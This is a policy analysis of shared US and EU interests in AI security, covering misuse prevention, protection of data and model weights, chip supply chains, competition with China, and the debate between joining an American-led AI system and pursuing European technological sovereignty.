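# Shared US and EU interests in AI security: misuse, data protection and competition with authoritarian states

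## How the United States and the European Union reached this point

The United States and the European Union govern artificial intelligence in different ways. The EU has a general law, the AI Act of 2024, which applies to any company that puts AI systems or models on its market. The US federal government has no equivalent and relies on voluntary testing agreements with developers and on export controls (limits on sending goods, software or technology to particular countries or people), while individual states write their own laws. Officials on both sides nevertheless name much the same dangers: terrorists using AI to build a weapon, hostile states getting hold of sensitive data, and China taking the lead in a technology with military uses. It is unclear whether these shared concerns can bring the two sets of rules into lasting alignment.

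The United States and the European Union share three interests in AI security. The first is preventing catastrophic misuse, which means stopping people from deliberately using AI to cause mass harm, chiefly through biological or chemical weapons or large cyberattacks. This does not include accidents or the everyday harms that a good part of the AI Act addresses, such as bias in hiring tools.

Securing data means keeping sensitive information away from hostile states. Such information includes health records, location histories, trade secrets, government files and the weights of advanced AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's consent.

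Staying ahead of authoritarian competitors, above all China, means leading in AI models, the chips and data centres behind them, and the technical standards other countries adopt. This is an industrial interest as much as a security one, and allies compete with each other over it too. A European order for American chips may strengthen the common lead over China, but it also deepens Europe's dependence on American suppliers. Selling chips widely abroad can even weaken security, because it makes them harder to keep from China.

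A compromise could range from shallow to deep. In the shallowest form, the testing bodies on each side would agree on methods, test the same models and share their findings, and each government would decide how to use the results. In a deeper form, both sides would write the same technical standards into their rules, so that a developer could run one safety process instead of two. The deepest form would be mutual recognition, in which each side accepts work done under the other's system. In a narrow version, European regulators would accept a test that an American body ran but judge the result by European law. In a broad version, a company that complied with American rules would count as complying with the AI Act. The broad version requires American rules for the EU to recognise, which is difficult while so much of the American system is voluntary. To last, any of these arrangements would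 have to survive a change of president, a tariff dispute or an adverse court ruling.

### Who holds what

Most of the leading AI companies are American. *AI power play* (Batista Cabanas and Heinz, 2026) counted 40 foundation models (large models that serve as the base for many applications) from the United States, 15 from China and three from all of Europe. Such counts depend heavily on which models qualify, but other measures also show the United States ahead. According to the European Policy Innovation Council's *AI Competitiveness Tracker* (EPIC, 2026), the EU has at most 9% as many large-scale models per person as the United States.

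American companies also design most AI chips. Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*. Five American cloud companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of research on who has the chips.

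EPIC's data from late November 2026 put 5.1% of global AI chip computing power in the 27 EU countries, against 72% in the United States and 9.9% in China. The EU is mainly short of AI chips, since the gap in total data centre capacity is much narrower, at 12 gigawatts in the EU and 39 in the United States. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), part of a scenario about the continent's future, also estimates Europe's share of AI computing power at roughly 5%, down from 6–7% in early 2025, but includes Norway and Britain. It projects that this share will rise to 8% in 2028 if most announced projects go ahead, then fall back towards 5% by 2031 as other regions build faster.

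The 5% figure may overstate Europe's position, since American companies can own chips in European data centres. The European Commission reported in a June 2026 proposal on cloud and AI that three non-EU companies controlled over 70% of the European cloud market. European providers had 15%, down from 29% in 2017. Public money has not closed the gap. Stanford HAI counted about $3.7 billion in European government AI contracts from 2013 to 2024, nearly half of it from Britain, while private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025.

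Europe's strengths lie further up the supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuit patterns. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells these machines, and it buys critical components from the German firms Zeiss and Trumpf. Belgium is home to IMEC, a research centre where the world's chipmakers develop future manufacturing methods together. Europe 2031 forecasts that the supply of lithography machines will be the main constraint on the growth of AI computing worldwide for the rest of the decade, which suggests how much bargaining power ASML could give Europe.

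Europe is also a very large market. By EPIC's figures, business adoption of AI is as high in the EU as in the United States, and individual use of generative AI is slightly higher. Companies that want to reach the EU's 450 million potential users have to deal with European law.

None of this translates directly into power for governments. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguished where AI supply-chain companies have their headquarters from where production happens, and warned that neither connection alone establishes government control. For example, US pressure played a large part in deciding where the Dutch company ASML could sell its high-end lithography machines. Calcara and Meyers (2026), in *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, recount how Washington pressed the Netherlands to stop exports of the machines to China, over the company's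 opposition.

### Who decides

In the EU, the European Commission proposes laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, amend and adopt them. The process is slow. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. According to a chronology from European Sources Online, a documentation service, the Council settled its position in December 2022 and the Parliament followed in June 2023. They reached a deal that December, and the law appeared in the EU's Official Journal in July 2024. The Commission's AI Office now supervises general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of tasks.

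The EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states, so intelligence services and armed forces answer to national governments, and national authorities license sensitive exports. American officials can compare methods for testing models with the AI Office, but they have to discuss ASML's exports with the Dutch government.

Member governments also closely monitor what the Commission agrees on their behalf. The Council of the European Union's *Revised draft EU-U.S. Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022) shows that the Commission had to seek their endorsement even for a non-binding statement before a meeting with the Americans in December 2022. The governments do not always act together. By August 2026, 18 of the 27 member states, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain, had signed up to the joint purchasing of computing power that the EU set up that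 year, according to Magenta's *The EU challenges the US and China over artificial intelligence* (2026).

In the United States, the White House sets the direction through executive orders and strategy documents. The Commerce Department does much of the detailed work. One of its bureaus writes export controls, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The State Department handles diplomacy, but Commerce shares some of that work. According to Curl, Commerce's tasks under the administration's 2025 AI strategy include arguing abroad, jointly with State, for "innovation-friendly" governance and working with the Defense Department to get allies to adopt American export controls.

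A president can cancel a predecessor's executive orders. Only an act of Congress can generally bind a later administration or override state AI laws. The Trump administration has signalled that it wants to limit those state laws, as Biometric Update's *White House AI Action Plan charts high-stakes path to global dominance* reported. European negotiators therefore can't be sure whether an American commitment will outlast the administration that made it, or whether it will apply in states with their own AI laws, such as California.

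### From the Trade and Technology Council to the AI Action Plan

The US and EU set up the Trade and Technology Council (TTC) in 2021, early in Joe Biden's presidency, so that senior officials could coordinate on trade and technology. It could not make binding rules. Its main plan for AI, the *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022), sets out three strands of work. In the first, experts would agree on definitions of terms such as "risk" and "robustness". In the second, they would cooperate on international technical standards and build a shared public collection of methods for measuring trustworthiness. In the third, they would keep a common tracker of existing and emerging AI risks and develop tests that each side could use.

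The governments left out most of the questions that an AI law has to answer. They acknowledged that they might disagree about who should assess risks, who should bear legal responsibility for managing them, and how much to leave to voluntary action. They added that the shared collection of methods would not constrain either side's regulation. The European Commission's summary of a later public event, *Stakeholder Event on the EU-U.S. TTC Joint Roadmap for Trustworthy AI* (2023), states that both sides would keep "full autonomy" and that the council would not produce standards. Jeanmaire (2023), in *Building a Transatlantic Consensus on AI Governance*, called the meeting that launched the roadmap pivotal, but thought the council's non-binding nature would limit its impact.

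The roadmap's plans also contain nothing about weapons, hostile states or China. The common ground in 2022 was democratic values and human rights, and the first standards listed were to cover trustworthiness, bias and risk management. Because the roadmap wasn't based on shared security interests, it is a poor test of whether those interests can support an agreement.

US and EU ministers met on 5 December 2022, and the EU's governments adopted their common position on the AI Act the next day. The EU was settling the content of its binding rules while its officials discussed terminology with the United States.

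The EU's AI Act is formally a law about trade inside Europe. Its purpose, according to the European Commission's *Article 1*, is to improve the EU's internal market and promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights and supporting innovation. The Act sets common rules for selling and using AI systems, bans certain practices, and imposes stricter requirements as the risk rises. It addresses catastrophic misuse mainly through extra safety duties for the most capable general-purpose models. It exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, the bans applied from February 2025 and the provisions on general-purpose models from August 2025.

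The council came closer to security matters at its sixth meeting, in Leuven in April 2024. In the White House's *U.S-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024), the AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute, a new testing body in the Commerce Department, committed to a dialogue on benchmarks, potential risks and future trends. The stated aim was to "minimize divergence as appropriate" between the two systems. The governments also promised to work towards safeguards for biotechnology with both civilian and military uses, citing the risks of combining it with AI. They extended a joint early-warning system for chip supply disruptions that had already helped them monitor the gallium and germanium markets. Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, expected the dialogue to produce "something much more tangible", according to Nextgov's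 *US, EU update shared AI taxonomy, unveil new research alliance* (2024).

The U.S. AI Safety Institute and the European AI Office held the first session of their technical dialogue on 11 July 2024. It covered watermarking (marking AI-made content so that people can identify it), government computing infrastructure, and AI for the public good, in particular weather modelling, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue* (2024). These topics are useful but far removed from misuse risks such as biological weapons. In November, the United States became the first chair of an International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which provided a wider forum for cooperation. The U.S. Department of Commerce listed the EU among the network's ten initial members. The Biden administration, which had set up these arrangements on the US side, left office two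 months later.

American policy then changed quickly. In January 2025 President Trump revoked several of his predecessor's AI directives, as the law firm Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) recounts. The Trade and Technology Council stopped meeting. In June the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute as CAISI, dropping "safety" from the title. The administration also withdrew the AI diffusion rule, issued late in Biden's term, which would have given some EU countries easier access to American AI chips than others. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, described the new approach as a shift from restricting American AI technology abroad to promoting it.

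The administration set out that approach in July 2025 in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*. Its stated goal is to win a race for "global dominance" in AI. Its three parts cover faster innovation with less regulation, more data centres and power supply, and leadership in international diplomacy and security. Abroad, the United States is to sell its AI technology to allies, tighten enforcement of chip export controls and counter Chinese influence in international bodies, turning its present lead into "an enduring global alliance". The plan also covers testing frontier models for national security risks and investing in biosecurity. To protect the most valuable data, it directs CAISI to help developers guard their technology against hackers, as Cybersecurity Dive noted. The plan is a strategy for federal agencies, however, and does not by itself impose legal duties on AI companies.

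All three shared interests therefore appear in the American plan, alongside an attack on the European way of pursuing them. Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* highlights the administration's complaint about international bodies that promote "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct. The law firm also points to the other half of the argument, that China may fill the gap if Americans stay away from such bodies. Rivalry with China thus gives Washington a reason both to keep talking to Europeans about rules and to press them for lighter ones.

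Calcara and Meyers argue that transatlantic coordination on AI and national security was already limited under Biden. They see little consultation with allies under either president, but think the second Trump administration has gone further by treating allies mainly as export markets. The two sides did cooperate closely on sanctions and export controls after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In April 2026, Calcara and Meyers thought a grand strategic agreement on AI was unfeasible for the time being. In June the EU joined Pax Silica, a non-binding American-led partnership on AI supply chains. In July it amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) to make the law simpler to apply.

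## The case that common threats can carry a lasting agreement

In June 2026, the month the EU joined Pax Silica, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued for a much closer partnership at the G7 summit in Evian, France. "We use each other's trusted technology, and our financial systems are interconnected," she told the leaders and AI executives at lunch, Payne and Brice reported for Reuters. She said it was therefore in both sides' interest for Europeans to be able to use the best AI models safely. A few days earlier, a US order had led the American developer Anthropic to switch off its newest models for all users. According to Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026), EU officials avoided a public quarrel over this and pressed for more cooperation instead.

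Banks are an example of what von der Leyen had in mind. Anthropic's Mythos model finds flaws in software so that defenders can fix them, but cybersecurity experts think it could also greatly speed up attacks on banks. Trouble at a large US or European bank would soon spread across the Atlantic.

She compared AI to aviation, where the United States and the EU lead the world in safety: "We test planes before flying them." According to To Manifesto, a Greek news site, she added that the US commerce secretary was leading voluntary checks on new models and that the EU had similar goals, backed by law. Her comparison leaves out the main disagreement, which is whether testing should be mandatory. An airliner cannot legally carry passengers until a regulator has certified it, whereas American AI developers can choose whether to submit their models for testing.

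### The argument in four steps

Von der Leyen's remarks contain most of a longer argument, which in its strongest form runs as follows:

1. AI misuse crosses borders, so each side is exposed to the other's failures.
2. Neither side can contain misuse alone.
3. Each side holds something the other needs.
4. Both would rather have democracies write the rules than China.

If all this is true, cooperation benefits both sides, whatever they think of each other's regulation. The common threats don't depend on who is US president, so supporters expect an agreement based on them to last.

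Misuse crosses borders. A criminal can use a model running in Virginia to attack a hospital in Lyon, and a pathogen designed with AI would spread from one country to another. But this doesn't prove that the US and EU need common rules, since each could do a lot to protect its own hospitals and banks.

The claim that neither side can contain misuse alone is more contestable, because most frontier developers are American and Washington could arguably manage without help. But Washington also wants to sell AI technology around the world, and Calcara and Meyers point out that such exports create chances for buyers to divert chips, for model weights to leak and for intermediaries to let outsiders in. Allies who police their own territory would take over part of the monitoring. Existing international bodies are poorly suited to this. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main agreement on exports with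 both civilian and military uses, includes Russia, and its members have been unable to take decisions since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, published by the German Marshall Fund, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, concludes that no export control regime for frontier AI will be credible unless countries such as Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea take part.

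According to the same paper, the best Chinese models reportedly have most of the capabilities of Anthropic's Fable 5, the less powerful of the two models that went offline. A joint US–European restriction would not reach those models either. Cooperation could slow the spread of the most dangerous capabilities and help both sides prepare for them, but it probably could not contain them for long.

Dutch lithography machines and American chip designs are the standard example of mutual need, and telecoms offers another. US officials campaigning against China's Huawei in 5G networks had no American supplier to offer, so they often promoted Sweden's Ericsson and Finland's Nokia, according to a 2023 piece by Elluru, Tobin and Martin for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. Other countries want to work with Europe too. *How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI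 race* (Blablová, Němečková and colleagues, 2026) mapped the EU's AI ties with 12 countries and found that the EU was a sought-after partner as well as a laggard.

The need is not equal on both sides, however. Von der Leyen told the G7 that the United States and Europe together make up 70% of the global AI market, but most of that must be American. Calcara and Meyers think Europe has real leverage but struggles to use it collectively, partly because some member states want to keep the Commission out of export controls altogether.

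At Evian almost everyone agreed that democracies should write the rules. French President Emmanuel Macron announced a platform on which democracies would define standards for frontier models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter", according to Axios' *New global order* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an American-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, was warier. He told Politico that a company or country becomes "unassailable" abroad by owning and enforcing the standards. The shared preference for democratic rules is real, but it leaves open which democracy would write them.

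### A club of democracies

Supporters of cooperation draw two quite different plans from these premises. The broader one, which Calcara and Meyers propose for the long run, is a club of the EU, the United States and perhaps Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. Members would build a common market and accept that each is better at different parts of the AI supply chain. They would stop using unilateral measures to bargain with one another and would share the burdens of economic and national security policy.

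The Dutch company ASML shows why sharing burdens matters. Giambertoni (2026), in *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, a study for the research organisation RAND, considers limits on ASML's sales to China necessary. But those sales also help pay for research that American AI hardware depends on. ASML now bears much of the cost of a policy that the US government wanted. In a club, the other members would presumably have to make up some of the loss, for example by funding research or guaranteeing orders.

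The idea predates the current generation of AI. In a 2020 paper based on more than 260 documents, researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center argued for cooperation on the grounds of human welfare, competition with authoritarian governments, and shared values. Their 16 recommendations included a coalition of like-minded countries, joint work against industrial espionage, and talks on AI regulation early enough to prevent conflicting laws.

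*Tech 2030* (2025), from the Washington think tank CEPA, proposes something closer to a bargain. The United States would reassure Europeans that it will not use a "kill switch" on technology they rely on, and the EU would replace its patchwork of national export controls with a single list. The two would also sign a semiconductor pact. The Commission would apply the AI Act in a way that makes compliance easier, while CAISI works with its European counterparts. CEPA's advisers on the plan included a former Swedish prime minister, a member of the European Parliament and a public policy director at Meta, which stands to gain from lighter European rules.

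If the broad version is right, binding commitments should follow, such as a common control list, a legal promise not to cut off allies, or safety standards with penalties. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) cites two precedents from finance. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write standards against money laundering, and countries that ignore them risk being blacklisted, which damages their access to financial markets. National regulators also enforce Basel III, the bank capital rules adopted after the 2008 financial crisis.

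The G7 summit in Evian produced no binding commitments, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. In their *Leaders statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), the G7 leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the risks of frontier AI, and a group of cyber experts to share more information "as appropriate".

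This is only weak evidence against the club, because Calcara and Meyers never expected it soon. But a long-run prediction without a date is hard to refute, so a better test is whether the likely members are moving toward forming the club. The broad version will look much less plausible if they keep using access to technology as leverage against one another, or if Washington relaxes controls on China in a bilateral deal without consulting Europe.

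### One problem at a time

The narrow version of this case begins with problems that both sides already want to solve. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* advises Europeans to stop proposing "AI safety" initiatives, since the phrase has become politically contentious in Washington, and to offer to work on catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, children's safety or privacy instead.

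The paper argues that American policy changed less than American rhetoric. Rules on how federal agencies use high-risk AI resemble some from the Biden years. The United States also stayed in the international network of AI safety institutes, which has since dropped the word "safety" from its name. Where the federal government is not interested, European officials could go to the states. The paper suggests contacts between the EU's AI Office and the agencies in California and New York that handle those states' laws on frontier developers. Child safety may be the easiest subject for such contacts, because President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws exempts it.

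Some proposals have little to do with security. The German Marshall Fund's *Where Transatlantic AI Cooperation Can Still Work* recommends building public datasets for uses such as cancer diagnosis and weather forecasting. For sensitive records, researchers could use federated learning. Each hospital trains a model on its own patients' data and sends only the changes in the model to a central server, so the raw records never leave the hospital. The server combines the changes and returns an improved model. Federated learning reduces the privacy risk but does not remove it, because people can sometimes work out whose data went into a model. The United States and the EU agreed to use such methods in a 2023 arrangement on AI research, which the paper recommends reviving.

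Calcara and Meyers's short-run advice is closer to the security interests at issue:

- Hold regular talks so that neither government surprises the other.
- Plan together for AI security risks, including how to respond if another country retaliates.
- Bring companies in, so that officials know what the technology can really do.
- Set up a small, informal group on AI export controls to share information, watch for diverted chips and align enforcement in particular sectors.
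- Act jointly to stop China from flooding the market for legacy chips, the older types that remain essential in many products.

The case for a lasting agreement relies most on legacy chips. Both sides have manufacturers to protect and customers who need the chips, so their interests are closer there than in AI. Successful cooperation on chips might also persuade Washington that the EU can be a security partner as well as a market. It is uncertain whether trust would spread in this way, since the Trade and Technology Council also began with modest technical tasks, which led to little.

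Another reason to start small, according to Giambertoni, is that some projects are worthwhile however AI develops. She considers four futures, which differ in whether general-purpose or specialised AI makes the most money and in how openly developers share advanced models. In all four, the United States benefits from making tests and standards compatible and from securing the supply of lithography machines. These projects are therefore less risky than a grand agreement that could rest on a wrong forecast.

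*Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* proposes a transatlantic working group where governments would settle disputes over frontier AI exports before they escalate. The group would build on a cybersecurity agreement that the United States and the EU have committed to pursue, under which each would recognise the other's work. In time, it could help form a wider coalition of the countries that control key parts of the supply chain.

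If the narrow version is right, technical work should survive political quarrels. The evidence so far is mixed. The German Marshall Fund paper reports that trust between American and European cyber specialists held up during the June dispute, thanks to years of joint operations. But the 2023 research arrangement needs reviving, so it did not survive the change of president intact. CAISI, the natural American partner for the EU's AI Office, had no leader by November 2026, and the White House was drawing it closer, according to Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026).

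It also matters which work survives. Joint model testing and shared warnings about cyberattacks are much better tests of whether fear of misuse, or of China, can hold an agreement together than weather datasets are. The datasets might outlast any number of tariff disputes simply because nobody has a reason to fight over them.

### Why the Biden years produced so little

One objection is that most of these common interests already existed under President Biden, who wanted to work with Europe and had a forum for it. AI standards were on the Trade and Technology Council's agenda from its first meeting in September 2021, according to the German Marshall Fund (2024), but little came of them beyond the roadmap and the technical dialogue. Even the rivalry with China did not unite the two sides. Bermingham reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the joint statement from the council's fourth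 meeting, in Sweden in 2023, mentioned China only twice because EU negotiators had watered it down.

One reply from supporters is that the council was the wrong instrument. Giambertoni finds that existing transatlantic bodies handle dialogue and research reasonably well but have never produced a strategic partnership. She means a formal, durable arrangement that aligns resources, rules and incentives and gives both sides some protection from short-term politics. The council was never designed to do that, so its record doesn't show that such an arrangement would fail.

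Another reply is that the threat was too distant. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the same governments quickly agreed on a list of goods to withhold, including machine tools and microelectronics. AI misuse may now be becoming as concrete a threat. By 2026 a single model could worry bank supervisors in both the US and Europe, and the heads of the leading American AI developers were asking for international standards.

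This is the best of the replies, but it supports the case for a lasting agreement on misuse more than for one on China. Russia had invaded a neighbour of the EU, while China has done nothing comparable to Europe. Calcara and Meyers note that coordinating export controls has been harder when China is the target.

The regulatory gap has also narrowed from the European side. The German Marshall Fund's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* describes a study tour on which American lawmakers met many people who wanted to simplify the rules. The lawmakers had expected to find officials devoted to heavy regulation.

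CEPA advises patience, and the alliance has survived the Suez crisis, France's departure from NATO's military command, the invasion of Iraq and Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance. This history is good evidence that the two sides keep working together after bad quarrels, but it doesn't show that they go on to write common rules for technology. Writers have been calling for such rules for years. Echikson and Klotsonis were already warning in an article for CEPA around the end of 2021 that China might win if democracies fought over AI.

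The replies support the narrow version better than the broad one. They explain why a weak forum achieved little and why specialists might now achieve more, but they give little reason to expect governments to bind themselves. The broad version may soon be tested. In late November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that Brussels was considering a global deal on AI now that the US midterm elections were over.

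## The cases for joining an American-led system and for European independence

Europe relies on American AI and cannot quickly replace it. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimates in *The geopolitics of AGI* that European models are six to twelve months behind American and Chinese ones. It also estimates that EU start-ups attract 6% of the world's venture funding for AI. Hardly anyone in the debate disputes this dependence. American officials conclude that Europe should build on American technology and specialise in what it does well. Others advocate technological sovereignty, the EU's aim of acting without depending on foreign technology suppliers, and argue that Europe should reduce its exposure while it still can.

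### Everyone on the American stack

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs and the architect of Pax Silica, put the American offer bluntly in January 2026: "We want everyone on the American stack." The AI stack is the set of layers an AI service depends on, from chips and data centres to models and applications. In the Hudson Institute transcript *Pax Silica* (2026), Helberg says the United States has to win on three fronts: the best technology, the largest market share and secure supply chains. He argues that excellent technology would not win the race if nobody used it, and compares AI to an app store, which needs the most apps to succeed.

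Helberg's essay *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, published in the week the EU joined Pax Silica, attacks the idea that every country needs its own computers, data and models. He borrows a Silicon Valley argument that a firm copying an existing product enters a crowded market and sees its profits disappear, while a firm that makes something new has the market to itself. In the same way, he argues, if forty governments each fund a national AI champion, they will spend billions on copies of the same thing, in markets too small to support even one, and the frontier will have moved on by the time they finish. He calls the result "synchronized mediocrity". He wants countries to aim instead for "innovation sovereignty", the power to create what doesn't exist yet, and to trade with trusted partners for the rest.

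The economic argument is sound but incomplete, because governments have other reasons to build infrastructure. *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, from the newsletter consensusdrift, points out that a state may want infrastructure even if it never makes a profit, because it provides continuity, bargaining power and a fallback if the usual supplier stops delivering.

Helberg's best example is 5G. With no domestic supplier, the United States bought its network equipment from allies, and American firms concentrated on the cloud services, software and AI that run over it. This worked well. But the United States had little to fear from depending on Swedish and Finnish suppliers, since neither country could have used that against it. Europe's position with American AI is different, because the United States is the stronger power and guarantees much of Europe's defence.

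He blames regulation for much of Europe's weakness and thinks the AI Act all but guarantees that the EU will have no AI industry. That is too strong, since the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied only from August 2025, when American developers were already far ahead. Some Europeans share part of his complaint. The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), an open letter from European founders and scientists, lists "Simplification over Suffocation" as the first of its five priorities. But the experts whom the EU's AI Office consulted in 2026 called computing power and energy the most urgent needs for the next two years. They also wanted more legal certainty about training data, according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026).

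Helberg also argued that regulation weakens the alliance. He said the US and EU largely agreed on supply chains and unfair Chinese competition, but that their differences over software and AI were the biggest obstacle to working together. Five months later the EU joined Pax Silica with the AI Act still in force, so these differences were evidently a smaller obstacle than he thought.

Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, makes a softer offer. As consensusdrift recounts, he told governments at a summit in India in February 2026 that they could have "sovereign infrastructure, sovereign data, sovereign models" by adopting American technology. American companies would sell packages adapted to each country, and a partner's own leading AI firms could be included. A country would control where its data is stored and which rules apply without having to make its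 own chips. This offer is closer than Helberg's essay to what many European governments want.

The Center for Data Innovation's *AI sovereignty makes everyone weaker* (2025) argues most clearly that separate AI stacks help China. It contends that open trade among partners strengthens them against China's state-backed model, while trade barriers and duplicate infrastructure waste their resources. But it also faults Washington for presenting the choice as being a customer of either the United States or China, because countries that feel like clients start looking for sovereignty. CNAS (2026) likewise sees many governments that are developing their own AI as hedging against Washington changing the rules or restricting access.

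European customers could also pay heavily for a separate stack. ICLE, an American law and economics centre, argues that a rule excluding non-EU computing providers would mostly hurt European users. The largest AI developers have already booked scarce capacity for years ahead, and the EU cannot increase the supply of advanced chips by regulation.

### Making the dependence mutual

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, makes a version of the case for an American-led system from the allies' perspective. He writes about "middle powers", countries with substantial economies but no frontier AI of their own. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that these countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

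In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Leicht argued that adoption could also bring bargaining power. An AI model might design a cancer drug, but someone still has to test it and build the plant that makes it. European, Japanese and South Korean firms are good at that kind of work. If American AI developers come to rely on them, cutting off those countries would hurt American companies too.

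His most concrete proposal is to trade computing power for access:

1. American developers need more data centres to run their models. A European country offers them about a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years.
2. In return, the developer promises in writing to sell that country whatever models it sells in the United States.
3. If Washington later considers restricting foreign access, the developer risks breaking its contracts and losing the capacity. It therefore has a reason to lobby for an exemption, as does Nvidia.

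Leicht would rather make these deals with companies than with the US government, because the government can bring unrelated disputes into the talks. He cites the UK–US Technology Prosperity Deal, in which American negotiators raised food safety standards.

Slow permitting is a serious problem for the plan. He thinks a developer would want a large data centre within 18 to 24 months, but permits in the EU often take more than 48 months, according to the Centre for Future Generations. RAND has advised the European Commission to create special zones with a deadline for approving projects. Without something like these zones, Europe would have little to trade.

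The interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that companies may be powerless once the US government decides that national security is at stake, as the June order against Anthropic suggested. Leicht called the order a red herring because Americans lost access to the Fable 5 model too, so a promise of equal access would technically have held. The promise is meant to prevent American businesses from having plenty of advanced AI while allied businesses do not. He reasoned that if a model is safe enough to sell to every company in the United States, the security case for keeping it from allies is weak. For more sensitive models, allied firms would also have to meet security standards, including on their ties to China.

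This reply is less reassuring than it sounds. According to consensusdrift, the order covered only foreign nationals, and Anthropic shut out everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. A company that could check could have kept its American customers and cut off the Europeans.

In *The Moonshot*, written just after the order, Leicht (2026) still calls mutual dependence the best available strategy but doubts that any economic incentive "truly binds this sort of administration".

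### Access that nobody can take away

For supporters of European independence, the June order confirmed an old fear that another government could withdraw technology Europe relies on, and showed that Europe should not base its security on such technology. The reaction crossed party lines. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) lists Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Macron's party, alongside Jordan Bardella of the French far right and Geert Wilders of the Dutch far right among those who amplified calls for AI sovereignty.

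The European Commission has had an executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, Henna Virkkunen, since late 2024. An analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described her appointment as a move from rhetoric to implementation, but warned that the policy was bound to conflict with national interests. France has promoted the industrial side of the agenda. President Macron organised a summit in Paris where von der Leyen and ASML's chief executive backed several industrial AI initiatives (Kitson, 2026, *European AI initiative aims to narrow the technology gap with China*).

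The most detailed plan is *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026). The German economist Monika Schnitzer convened the senior experts behind it, including the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager. Vestager said, "We cannot allow Europe to become a playground for foreign powers" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one*).

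The strategy aims to guarantee access to frontier AI, whether the models are foreign or European. It concentrates on foreign models because a successful European project would be so expensive. Willing member states would use Europe's existing leverage, above all ASML's lithography machines, to get better terms. Europe would also triple its share of the world's AI computing capacity, to 15% by 2030. Because the global total is growing fast, Europe's actual capacity would have to far more than triple. The Europe 2031 forecast has the share peaking at 8%, which suggests that the target is far beyond current plans.

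Europe could gain from having its own models and data centres even if it continued to buy most of its AI from the United States, because a buyer with even a mediocre alternative can refuse a seller's worst terms. Having capabilities that the seller needs also strengthens a buyer's bargaining position.

Blockmans (2026) calls for "selective technological sovereignty" in *Tech tightrope. Elements for a positive transatlantic agenda*, a paper for the International Centre for Defence and Security, a think tank in Tallinn. He considers complete self-sufficiency unrealistic and economically undesirable, and argues that the EU should reduce its most critical dependencies while still cooperating with the United States on AI safety, chips and cybersecurity. The EU's means of pressure include public procurement, competition policy, investment screening and export controls, but he warns that using them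 could raise prices for European businesses, invite coercion and speed up the separation of markets. Overly enthusiastic enforcement of the AI Act could also provoke American retaliation.

### How much independence?

European independence can mean several different things. Full self-sufficiency would require European chips, data centres, models and applications, and almost nobody with a detailed plan proposes it. A more limited project would build a European frontier model on imported chips. The most limited version would have Europe hold a few indispensable positions in a supply chain it shares with others. A foreign government could still cut off Europe's access, but it would hurt its own economy by doing so.

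RAND recommends that the EU pursue "strategic indispensability" by building AI infrastructure that it can use to negotiate continued access to computing power and frontier models, rather than betting on sovereignty across the AI stack. Encompass' *Europe’s Tech Sovereignty Package is about reducing risk not building strength* criticizes the EU's 2026 package of technology measures and reaches a similar view. It argues that Europe's problem is partly that "too few others depend on Europe".

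ECFR's *Get over your X* goes further and sets out a plan to escape American technology. The European think tank expects an American backlash and would make concessions where necessary, without giving up the goal. It imagines a presidential order that cites European digital rules and taxes as a threat and lets the White House shut off cloud services, AI and military software to foreign users. The real order in June 2026 was much narrower, covering two models from one company, and had nothing to do with European regulation. It is therefore only partial evidence for the scenario that supporters of independence fear.

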